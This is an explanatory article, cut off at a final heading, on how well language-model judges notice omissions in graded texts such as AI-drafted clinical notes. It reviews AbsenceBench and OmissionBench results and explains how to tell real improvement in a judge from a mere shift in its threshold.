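# Getting language-model judges to notice what has been left out: which prompts and reasoning methods work

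## Why model judges take selected material at face value

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade a text, such as a summary, an exam answer, a patch of code or an argument. It returns a pass-or-fail verdict or a score, commonly from 0 to 10, and usually a rationale, meaning its written reasons for the grade.

People turn to model judges mainly because human graders cost too much. Software now drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations on a very large scale. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the standard check is a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Developers also use models to write the answer keys, rubrics and reward signals that define a correct answer for other AI systems. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as a promotion from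 examinee to examiner.

A shortened prompt for the clinical case might read:

> Below are the transcript of a consultation and a note written from it. Does the transcript support everything in the note? Answer PASS or FAIL, then give your reasons in one sentence.

Suppose a patient reports a three-week cough, mentions a penicillin allergy, and leaves with a prescription for an inhaler. The note records the cough and the inhaler but omits the allergy. A model judge might plausibly output "PASS. The cough, its duration and the inhaler all match the transcript." Each part of that rationale is true, but the omission could lead the next doctor who opens the file to prescribe penicillin.

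The missing allergy is an omission, a fact that should be in the judged text but is not. A commission is a false or altered statement in the text, such as a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone call, which Fox and colleagues found in two commercial products. A text without commissions can still mislead. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can lack a decision or condition that the meaning depends on, even when the source supports every claim. Fox and colleagues collect three published audits of AI-written clinical notes, in which omissions make up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

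The judge in the example made a credulous inference. It relied only on what the note showed and didn't consider what the writer left out or how the writer chose what to include.

### With the source in hand, and without it

In the clinical example, the judge's prompt contains both the full transcript and the note. The transcript states the allergy explicitly, so a careful enough comparison would find it.

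A model judge often sees only a seller's brochure or one side's brief, with nothing to compare it against. An interested party chose what to include, so the material can be true and still mislead. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, cites work that turns real news into misinformation through controlled, step-by-step omission. The judge can only reason about who selected the material and what that person would have wanted to leave out. Treating the material as a representative sample instead is called selection neglect, and people do it too, in experiments that a later section describes.

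Selection neglect can lead to large errors. For example, a manufacturer runs ten tests on a product, which passes four and fails six. The brochure accurately reports only the four passes. A reader who takes these as the full record would estimate a pass rate of 100%, when the actual rate was 40%.

Take a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any results the reader counts every pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* passes in *n* tests, the probability of a pass rate θ is proportional to θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*), and the mean of that distribution is

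(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A naive reader of the brochure sees four tests and four passes, so *k* = 4 and *n* = 4, and the estimated pass rate is 5/6, or about 83%. A reader who knows that the company ran ten tests and reported every pass can infer that the other six failed, so *k* = 4 and *n* = 10, and the estimate is 5/12, or about 42%, which is half as high.

That reader needs to know both how many tests the company ran and that it reported every pass. Without the second fact, someone who knows there were ten tests can say only that between four and ten succeeded. Someone who knows the company hides its failures, but not how many tests it ran, cannot determine *n*. With a hundred tests and the same four passes, the estimate would be 5/102, about 5%. The naive estimate stays at 5/6 however many failures the company hides. Fact-checking the brochure line by line doesn't help, since all four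 lines are true.

If the judge also has the company's complete test log, though, the task again becomes a comparison, to find which log entries are missing from the brochure. That seems like a clerical task that a language model should manage.

### AbsenceBench

In 2025 most models were bad at noticing what had been left out of a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests about the simplest version of this task. Roughly a tenth of a document's lines are deleted, and the model is given the original and the shortened copy in the same prompt and must list the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are lists of the lines of code a programmer proposes to add or remove. For the poems, the prompt tells the model that it is helping a student who is reciting from memory and may have skipped lines. The test has 4,302 items,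 and the whole prompt averages about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short by current standards. An ordinary program could solve every item in one pass.

The score is F1, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model names) with precision (the share of the lines it names that are missing). Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a model could get a perfect score by copying the whole original.

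The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2 out of 100, scoring 95.4 on numbers, 87.3 on poetry and only 30.9 on pull requests. GPT-4o averaged 42.0. Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, averaged 14.7, although at the same length it gets a perfect score on the "needle in a haystack" test, which involves finding a planted, out-of-place sentence.

To check that the difficulty came from absence itself, Fu and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, inserting lines at the same rate instead of deleting them. The table gives F1 scores for two of the three models they tested this way. The last column gives scores for a version in which they wrote "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line.

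| Model | Documents | Lines inserted | Lines deleted | Lines deleted, gap marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Poems | 99.5 | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pull requests | 97.1 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Poems | 99.5 | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Pull requests | 92.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |

On average, the three models scored 56.9% lower on deletions than on insertions. This gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and the prompt said so. The models could therefore spot those lines by subject without comparing the two versions, which they couldn't do with the deleted lines. Even so, their scores on deletions were poor in absolute terms.

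In a side result, Fu and colleagues found that models scored worse when fewer lines were missing. They guess that when many lines in a row are deleted, the model can copy them from the original until it reaches a line that survived, while scattered gaps force it to stop and start again. If this carries over to judging, a single missing fact in an otherwise complete text would be among the hardest omissions for a model to notice.

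### Newer models

Later models do better, at least on the easy documents. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing machine-learning evaluations, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poetry and 100 on numbers. On pull requests it scored 44.7 with the original prompt, which tells the model to look only at changed lines, and 23.4 with a more generic prompt.

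The type of error on pull requests had also changed. Recall was 99.9% with the original prompt and 92.6% with the generic one, so the model was finding nearly everything that was missing. But it was also listing many lines that weren't missing, 13 per item with the original prompt and 26 with the generic one, when the true average was under four. A judge that behaved this way would catch bad texts but also fail good ones.

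Some of the improvement may come from the procedure rather than the model. In the first full run, F1 pooled over all documents was 71.3 with the original prompt and 58.6 with the generic one. These scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6 only after the experimenters split the work into chunks, checked row counts and order, and reran the chunks that needed it.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on AbsenceBench, tested eight model variants on the missing-line task, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They put stray spaces inside words, as scanning software often does. For those three model families, scores dropped at moderate levels of damage and partly recovered once spaces separated every letter. The dip was more pronounced for missing lines than for inserted ones. Reasoning mode helped GPT-5.2 at all levels of damage, but it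 mostly failed to help Gemini 3.0 Flash and sometimes lowered its scores. Adding three worked examples to Gemini 3.0 Flash's prompt didn't remove the dip either.

All of these models have newer successors, and the best of those may come close to solving plain deletions. Fu and colleagues' test covers only literal deletions, with the original text alongside, and they cautioned that solving it would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. The omissions a judge has to find are mostly facts, and a missing fact does not always correspond to a missing line. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues worked with, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place, so a writer can drop the main statement of a fact and leave a passing mention of it elsewhere.

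### Why a gap is hard to see

Fu and colleagues trace the difficulty of noticing omissions to attention, the mechanism current language models (transformers) use to move information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with the key of every token it can attend to. The better the match, the more that token contributes. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the shortened copy, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap.

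The placeholder column in the table shows a test of this idea. Marking each gap with "missing line" raised scores by an average of 41.9% across three models, compared with leaving the gaps unmarked. A row of ten underscores helped less, and the average gain for the two markers was 35.7%.

The gain is consistent with the attention account but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model a key to attend to, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where they were, which would help any reader, including a human. Even with the markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 on pull requests. Fu and colleagues call the account an initial hypothesis.

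There is also some direct evidence that attention can register absence in a limited way. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes "absence rules" in the first attention layer. Under such a rule, a feature responds to a particular word unless a second "distractor" word is also in the text and draws the attention away. In one example the distractor is "twitter", so an active feature indicates that "twitter" is absent. This mechanism detects the absence of one specific word that the model has learned to track, but a judge checking whether anything at all is missing needs a much broader one.

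Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. A reviewer can challenge an extra item because it is on the page, but to notice a missing item the reviewer has to come up with it, which amounts to redoing the writer's job. Models are much worse at producing a complete set than at judging its members one at a time. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model family, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when the model judged each word separately, and from 0.26 to 0.48 when it had to list all the words that qualified.

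Models also caught extra entries six to seven times as often as missing ones when they reviewed answer keys with planted errors. After Chen and colleagues subtracted false alarms on correct keys, detection was 0.30 for extra entries and 0.09 for missing ones, and the interval around the 0.09 included zero. The main experiments ran with reasoning switched off. Switching it on shrank GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing on a word-list task from 0.259 to 0.008, but Chen and colleagues found no similarly reliable reduction when models had to write test suites for code, a task with no short rule to apply.

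Under either explanation, "is anything missing?" is a bad question to ask a model because it doesn't specify what to look for. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so this is only suggestive.

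### What a judge can do instead

Placeholders can't help a judge notice missing facts. Someone has to know that a fact is missing before they can mark its place, and finding that out is the judge's task. With a seller's brochure, there is also no full document in which to locate the gap.

When the source is available, one way around this is to start from it, because it still contains any fact the summary omits. Karkehabadi and colleagues change a single fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much the summary's probability under a language model drops. The probability should fall noticeably if the summary covers the fact and change little if it doesn't. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and someone still has to pick the fact to test.

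Most remedies only change what the judge is told or how it proceeds. The simplest is a sentence in the prompt telling it to look for what is missing. Others have it write a critique (a rationale that looks for faults) before it gives a verdict, or argue for the opposite verdict before it settles on one. A checklist asks the judge whether each of a set of named facts is present. The user can also pick a model that reasons at length before it answers. Where the full record is unavailable, the remedies have to address the selection itself, for instance by telling the judge who chose the evidence. Any of these may help a judge tell complete texts from incomplete ones, but it may also just make the judge stricter with every text, or change its written reasons without changing its grades. Fox and colleagues found that their judges were far better at spotting altered content than missing content.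 Most of the remedies they tried on clinical notes changed how many notes the judge flagged but did not make it usefully better at identifying the incomplete ones.

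## How to tell whether a change to the judge worked

Suppose a developer adds "also check whether anything important is missing" to a judge's prompt, and the judge then fails more of the incomplete notes in a test set. The judge may have become better at noticing omissions or only stricter in general, so the developer needs to test it on complete notes too. The developer also needs to record the judge's scores and rationales separately, because a prompt can change one without changing the other.

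A change to a judge can have four results, and they leave different traces:

| Result | Paired discrimination and AUC | Detection and false-alarm rates | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better separation | Rise | More detection at the same false-alarm rate | Usually names the missing fact more often |
| Threshold shift | About the same | Both rise, or both fall | May or may not change |
| New rationale, same scores | About the same | About the same | Names the missing fact more often |
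| No change | About the same | About the same | About the same |

Mixtures are common. A prompt can sharpen a judge slightly and make it much stricter at the same time.

### The measures

To measure paired discrimination, the tester has the judge score each flawed text and its clean twin in separate calls. If the flawed text scores lower in *W* of *N* pairs, and the two texts tie in *T* pairs, then

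paired discrimination = (*W* + *T*/2) / *N*.

The half credit for ties matters because model judges often give tied scores. In one comparison by Fox and colleagues, averaging eight answers from the judge instead of using one raised the share of outright wins from 27% to 43%. But averaging also broke many of the ties, which fell from 63% to 41%, so paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634.

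AUC applies the same formula to every pairing of a flawed text with a sound one, not just to twins. It is usually lower because the texts also differ in length, style and subject. But it is closer to real use, where the judge gets a single note with no twin to compare it with.

A pure threshold shift changes neither paired discrimination nor AUC, because the texts stay in the same order. For example, if a new prompt makes the judge take one point off every score, a rule that flags anything scoring 7 or less will now also flag the texts that used to score 8, whether they are complete or incomplete. The developer could have had the same effect by keeping the old prompt and raising the cut-off to 8.

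When a judge returns only pass or fail, it is hard to tell whether a change made it better at noticing omissions or only moved its threshold. With one such answer per text, the AUC reduces to (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2, which can change in either case. Asking for a score during testing is safer, even if the finished judge will return only pass or fail.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, make the same distinction between a judge's criterion, the point at which it commits to a preference, and its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. They wrote sets of answers in which each level contained everything in the level below plus one more required element, and asked judges to pick the better of two answers or call a tie. A stricter instruction about ties stopped Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from preferring one of two equally complete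 answers, but the model then also called ties between answers that differed by one element. It still picked correctly when they differed by five.

### Running the test

1. Start from a complete text, which becomes the clean twin.
2. Copy it, delete one fact, and write down what the fact was. Search the copy for other mentions of the fact, and either delete those as well or record that they remain.
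3. Run the old prompt and the new prompt on both texts, each in its own call, with the same model and settings. Repeat this several times.
4. Log the score and the rationale separately.
5. Have someone who can't see the scores mark whether each rationale names the deleted fact. Do this for the clean twins too, where a judge that reports the fact as missing is wrong.

The last step is to cross-tabulate the two records. This table uses invented numbers for 100 incomplete notes, judged under an old prompt and a new one that asks the judge to look for gaps.

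| Invented data, 100 pairs | Score falls below the clean twin's | Score does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, rationale names the missing fact | 5 | 5 |
| Old prompt, rationale does not name it | 13 | 77 |
| New prompt, rationale names the missing fact | 8 | 42 |
| New prompt, rationale does not name it | 10 | 40 |

Someone who read only the rationales would think the change worked, because the judge now names the missing fact in 50 notes instead of 10. But the score falls in 18 pairs under either prompt. Suppose it also rises in 12 and ties in 70 under both. Counting each tie as half, paired discrimination is then (18 + 35) / 100 = 0.53 before and after, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. Deleting a fact shouldn't make a note better, so the 12 rises are probably noise, and similar noise could account for most of the 18 falls.

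The 42 notes in which the judge names the missing fact but doesn't lower the score need a closer look. If the judge rarely makes the same complaint about the clean twins, it is noticing the omissions but not counting them in the score, and the developer may get better results by computing the verdict from the omissions it names. If it complains about the twins just as often, it is guessing at what notes tend to leave out.

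*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. A model judge scored 220 conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and added a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice, the only loose heading in its rubric. The pass-or-fail gate failed none of the 220 conversations. The fault lay in the software around the judge, because the developers had connected the gate to crashes and fixed checks but not to the judge's scores. Anyone who logged only the gate's verdict would have concluded that the judge noticed nothing.

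### OmissionBench

OmissionBench, which Fox and colleagues released in August 2026, applies the twin design to clinical notes. Its consultations come from recordings of UK doctors seeing actors who played patients, simulated American outpatient visits, and scripts the team wrote.

Fox and colleagues first had to produce complete notes. The two public collections they used include notes by clinicians, but a model's audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 notes it checked. The average was 10.7 per note in the UK collection, whose notes are terse by design, and 7.1 in the American one. The team therefore had a model extract a sheet of facts from each transcript without seeing any note, had three model critics audit the sheet, and used it to repair the clinician's note. To check the extraction, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves, and it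 recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest final check.

Deleting a fact was also hard. The team found every place where a note stated the fact, made the cuts, and asked models from two families whether the fact was gone, whether anything else had gone with it, and whether the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact passed. In many of the failures, a trace of the fact survived or it was obvious that text had been cut. When the team removed the main statement and deliberately left another mention, 114 of 151 attempts passed.

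They also graded how much each loss would matter to a patient. Two models grading without written guidance agreed little better than chance (a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric and a different pair of models, kappa rose to 0.662.

The evaluation set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with a commission, and 112 clean twins. In 150 of the omissions the fact is missing entirely, in 86 part of it remains, and in 57 it still appears in full elsewhere in the note. The commissions are 95 additions and 107 alterations.

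The eight baseline judges cover every combination of three choices:

- whether the prompt asks only if the transcript supports the note, or also if anything important is missing;
- whether the judge answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10;
- whether the judge answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

All eight use the same GPT-family model with no reasoning budget, and Fox and colleagues ran each of them three times.

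Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The weakest judge on omissions did no better than chance, even with the complete note available for comparison. The best judge scored 0.690 when the omitted fact was gone from the note entirely and 0.526 when the note still restated it in full elsewhere.

Without the twin, the results were even worse, with an AUC on omissions between 0.503 and 0.575. Two judges flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. When false alarms were limited to 10%, the best of the judges that gave scores caught 8.3% of the incomplete notes and flagged 6.5% of the complete ones.

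Biro and colleagues (2025) found no such gap among physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients, but their study was small. Twenty primary care physicians edited replies to 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* A summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. With only four errors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of error.

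### A threshold shift on MEDEC

Fox and colleagues checked their results on errors of commission against independent labels from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that physicians have marked as error-free or as containing exactly one error. They sampled 156 texts with an error and 144 without, and ran two prompts that were identical except that one added "AND complete" and a clause about omissions.

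With the addition, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge caught 14 more flawed texts and wrongly flagged 29 more sound ones. A developer who tested only flawed texts would have seen only the gain in detection, with a p-value of about 0.0001, and reported a clear success.

AUC was 0.800 for one prompt and 0.811 for the other. When Fox and colleagues set each prompt's cut-off to give a 10% false-alarm rate, the two caught the same share of flawed texts to three decimal places. The extra words had only made the judge stricter. If the judge had returned only verdicts, the yes-or-no formula would have given 0.675 without the extra words and 0.620 with them, and the developer might have concluded that they made the judge worse.

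The MEDEC test shows that asking about completeness makes a judge flag texts even when no omission has been planted. It can't show that asking fails to help with real omissions. MEDEC's errors are all substitutions and it has no source documents, so a judge has no omissions to find.

### Limits of the benchmark

Nearly all the headline results come from one model family. When Fox and colleagues re-ran two of the eight judges on Gemini 3.1 Pro, both still scored much higher on commissions (about 0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But the Gemini judge that scored notes for both support and completeness caught 19.9% of incomplete notes at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, far better than the same prompt did on the GPT-family model. The difference might be due to the model or to reasoning, which users can't switch off in Gemini's interface. The gap between commissions and omissions therefore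 looks fairly general, but the near-total failure on single notes may not extend to other models.

The errors are also artificial. Each flawed note contains only one, while a real note may contain several. Planted errors also seem easier to spot, since the best judge's paired discrimination on commissions was 0.939 on the benchmark and 0.827 on MEDEC. The commissions and most of the omissions come from different rounds of construction, which could exaggerate the gap between them, although the gap widened slightly when only the newer omissions were compared. The consultations are all in English and mostly from primary care.

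Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools. They compared several judges, including one from their own product, and they designed the fact-checking pipeline they recommend. They have released the prompts and benchmark data so others can check the work. However, the physician who validated samples of the work is on their team, and no outside clinician has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

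### Is the gain larger than the noise?

The same prompt can give different results from one run to the next. On a subset of 151 pairs, three runs of the best baseline judge had paired discrimination on omissions ranging from 0.531 to 0.649. A single run of an old prompt and a single run of a new one could therefore differ by 0.1 by chance alone.

It is also easy to overestimate how much data there is. OmissionBench's 293 omissions come from 112 consultations, and pairs from one consultation share a transcript, a clean twin and a list of facts. If a transcript is garbled, the judge may fail on every pair that depends on it. The remedy is to resample whole consultations:

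1. Draw 112 consultations at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the pairs that belong to them and recompute the difference between the prompts.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Repeated runs over the same notes aren't independent observations. When Fox and colleagues pooled three runs, the two yes-or-no judges that looked for omissions seemed to flag incomplete notes more often than complete ones, by 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors. Taking one majority verdict per note reduced the differences to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

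A prompt should be measured on different notes from the ones used to choose it. An automated search produced a prompt that gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones.

### Correcting a reported rate

People also use judges to estimate how many texts in a collection are bad, and the judge's own errors distort that estimate. Suppose that a share *θ* of the notes is incomplete, and that the judge has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*. It will flag a share

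*p* = *dθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

of the collection. Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction this way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *d* and *f* from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled.

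The correction works well for a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judging whether two items from different reviewers were similar had a detection rate of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If it called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%, and if it called 11% similar, the corrected figure would be 9.3%.

The same formula is useless for a judge that barely notices omissions. The best of the eight baseline judges has a detection rate of 8.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. If it flags 7% of a collection, the corrected share of incomplete notes is 28%; if it flags 8%, the share is 83%, and if it flags 9%, the share is 139%. The denominator *d* − *f* is only 0.018, so each percentage point of flags moves the estimate by 56 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. *Robust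 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a detection rate above the false-alarm rate, and two of the eight baseline judges do not meet this condition.

Published work also contains impossible results. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates were below zero for one catalogue, where the false-alarm estimate was based on three labelled items. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gate that never flags anything leaves nothing to correct.

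The correction also assumes that *d* and *f* are the same in the collection as in the calibration set. Fox and colleagues ran their best baseline judge on 261 notes from commercial products. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them, or 33%. The judge flagged 43 notes, or 16.5%, and correcting that share with the benchmark's error rates would give about 550%. On these notes the judge's actual detection rate was 29.9% and its false-alarm rate was 9.8%.

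An alternative called PPI++, also described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, avoids the division. It starts from the rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by a weighted difference between the judge's flag rates on the collection and on that set. PPI++ sets the weight to reduce variance, so an uninformative judge should get little weight, and the estimate is then hardly better than one from the human labels alone.

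### When the reference is another model

A judge can agree with a second model and still disagree with people, so checking it against another model doesn't replace human labels, even though they are expensive. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a group of model judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while human readers preferred them 58.0% of the time. All five judge configurations leaned the same way, but three weren't independent because they ran on the same underlying model.

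*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* found the same kind of split on work closer to judging omissions. The study had a language model analyse collections totalling 758 documents in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, either with a single prompt or through a series of structured steps that included looking for what was absent and challenging the argument. Judges from three model families all scored the structured version higher, by 7.6% to 32.0%. Even without a rubric, models preferred it in 96.2% of comparisons.

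Four experts compared the versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single prompt because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for its depth, and one saw no real difference. The model judges had rated the structured version most highly for bringing out hidden assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simpler one thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

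Four people are too few to show which version is better. Adding a fourth family of model judges wouldn't have settled it either, because another model is likely to reward a prompt that makes a judge list gaps and assumptions. Where experts disagree, the right reference is the spread of their opinions. They also need to form those opinions before they see the judge's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that displaying the model's verdict on the form where people entered their labels pulls the labels towards that verdict.

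## Telling the judge to look for what is missing

The cheapest way to change a judge is to reword its prompt. Suppose a judge checks only that the transcript supports everything in a note. Its developer can make any of these changes, from the mildest to the most thorough:

- widen the question to cover completeness as well as accuracy;
- delete any line that tells the judge to excuse omissions;
- add an instruction to report omissions;
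- ask for a list of the gaps;
- add worked examples of incomplete texts.

Fox and colleagues tried all five on OmissionBench, combining the last two in one prompt. The instruction and the list seem to have helped a little. But without a reasoning budget, the GPT-family judge caught no more than 10% of the incomplete notes with any reworded prompt that kept false alarms below 10%.

### Widening the question

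Four of the baseline judges include a question about completeness, and each has a counterpart that is identical except that it lacks this question. The table shows the effect of including it in each pair.

| Form of the answer | Detection | False alarms | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, asked once | 9.6% → 40.3% | 8.9% → 31.8% | 0.500 → 0.539 | 0.875 → 0.792 |
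| Yes or no, asked eight times | 9.6% → 42.3% | 7.4% → 32.1% | 0.509 → 0.591 | 0.904 → 0.869 |
| Score, asked once | 1.0% → 4.7% | 1.5% → 5.7% | 0.549 → 0.585 | 0.911 → 0.895 |
| Score, asked eight times | 2.4% → 8.3% | 2.1% → 6.5% | 0.582 → 0.634 | 0.944 → 0.939 |

In the first row, the detection rate quadrupled, but the false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled too. If 300 out of 1,000 notes were incomplete, this judge would flag 121 of the incomplete notes and 223 of the complete ones. Of the flagged notes, 35% would be incomplete, compared with 30% of all notes.

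Most of the change is therefore a threshold shift, but some is real improvement. Paired discrimination on omissions rose for all four judges, by 0.036 to 0.082. A gain of 0.04 means the judge orders four more pairs in every hundred correctly.

The wider question also made all four judges worse at catching commissions, especially the judges that answer yes or no. This may be because a judge that fails a third of complete notes will often fail the clean version of a note too, and then it can't give the version with the false statement a lower grade. If so, a developer who widens the question should at least ask for a score instead of a yes or no.

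### Deleting an excuse, or adding an instruction

Composo's production judge, which checks notes for accuracy, has a prompt containing the line "omissions are NOT errors". Developers have reason to write such lines, because a note should be shorter than the consultation, and a judge that flagged every missing remark would be useless. Fox and colleagues compared the original prompt with one without the line and one with an instruction to report omissions.

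| Version of the prompt | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line didn't help. The remaining prompt was still about accuracy, and the judge kept checking accuracy. Telling the judge to look for what was missing nearly doubled detection compared with deleting the line alone.

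Each version raised false alarms in 27 of 224 judgements on clean notes, though not the same 27. This is the only wording change in the study that raised detection without a measured increase in false alarms. The false-alarm rate may still have increased slightly, since the 224 judgements cover only 112 notes, too few to estimate the rate more closely than about six percentage points either way. But a rise as large as the 23 points from the wider question would have been hard to miss.

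It isn't clear why the instruction worked better than the wider question. The production judge's prompt is longer than the deliberately minimal baseline prompts, and its other guidance may have kept the judge from failing notes over trivia, but Fox and colleagues didn't test this. Even with the instruction, the judge's paired discrimination was 0.556 on omissions, compared with 0.886 on commissions with the original prompt.

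### A list of gaps and worked examples

The strongest single prompt that Fox and colleagues could write by hand was devoted to omissions and included eight worked examples. Using this prompt, the judge returned a score and free text, including a list of critical omissions. Its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.639, about the same as the best baseline judge's 0.634, but it needed only one call per note instead of eight. Each call cost about half a cent.

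A developer can turn this judge's output into a verdict in two ways. Flagging notes with low scores caught 8.4% of the incomplete notes, with 2.7% false alarms. Flagging any note for which the judge listed a critical omission, whatever its score, caught 9.6%, with 0.9% false alarms. So, at least for this prompt, it is better to compute the verdict from the omissions the judge lists than from its score. The difference in false alarms is about four judgements out of 224, so it could easily shrink in a larger test.

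The last column of the table below shows what proportion of the notes flagged by each of these judges would be incomplete, assuming that 30% of all notes in the collection are incomplete.

| Prompt | Detection | False alarms | Flagged notes that are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 32% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 35% |
| Production judge, original | 16.4% | 12.1% | 37% |
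| Production judge, line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% | 32% |
| Production judge, instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 48% |
| Hand-written omission judge, low score | 8.4% | 2.7% | 57% |
| Hand-written omission judge, any critical omission listed | 9.6% | 0.9% | 82% |

The 82% would fall to 58% if the true false-alarm rate were 3%. The judge would still miss nine in ten incomplete notes, so a clinic could use it to find some incomplete notes but not to confirm that a note is complete.

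This prompt was also much worse than the best baseline judge at detecting commissions, with a paired discrimination of 0.754 against 0.939. Fox and colleagues suggest that this may be because the prompt and all eight examples direct the judge's attention to omissions. A developer who uses such a prompt would need a second judge to check accuracy. The experiment can't show whether the examples or the list had the larger effect, because no version had one without the other.

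### Letting a program search for the wording

A program might find the right wording for a prompt if people can't. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a language model rewrite it using a written record of what went wrong, and keeps the new version if it scores better. Fox and colleagues ran three searches of this kind.

The first search produced 21 candidate prompts, all better at catching commissions than omissions, by 15 to 49 percentage points. The selected prompt wrongly flagged 2 of the 22 clean notes used during development (9.1%). On the full benchmark, its false-alarm rate was 21.9% and its detection rate 23.0%, so its flags barely distinguished flawed notes from clean ones. The second search, which started from the best baseline judge, accepted one rewrite that scored below the original and produced nothing usable.

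Before the third search, the team set aside 47 consultations. It let GEPA learn from 45 others and used 20 more to decide which rewrites to keep. One of the search's two targets was the best baseline judge. The winning rewrite improved that judge's paired discrimination on the 47 unseen consultations by 0.004, far less than the variation between runs. With the rewrite, the judge caught 11 of 131 incomplete notes, down from 17, at the same false-alarm rate.

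The other target was a judge that checks one fact at a time. Its rewrite did better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it but worse on the unseen ones, where the confidence interval ran from −7.4 to +2.7 points. Even the initial gain shouldn't have counted as an improvement, because the rewrite beat the original in 8 cases and lost in 3, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23).

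All three searches tested their candidates with reasoning switched off. The winning prompt from the first search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, which takes space to work through. The same prompt did considerably better when Fox and colleagues re-ran it with a reasoning budget. The searches' failure therefore applies to judges that answer straight away.

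### Judging answers to patients

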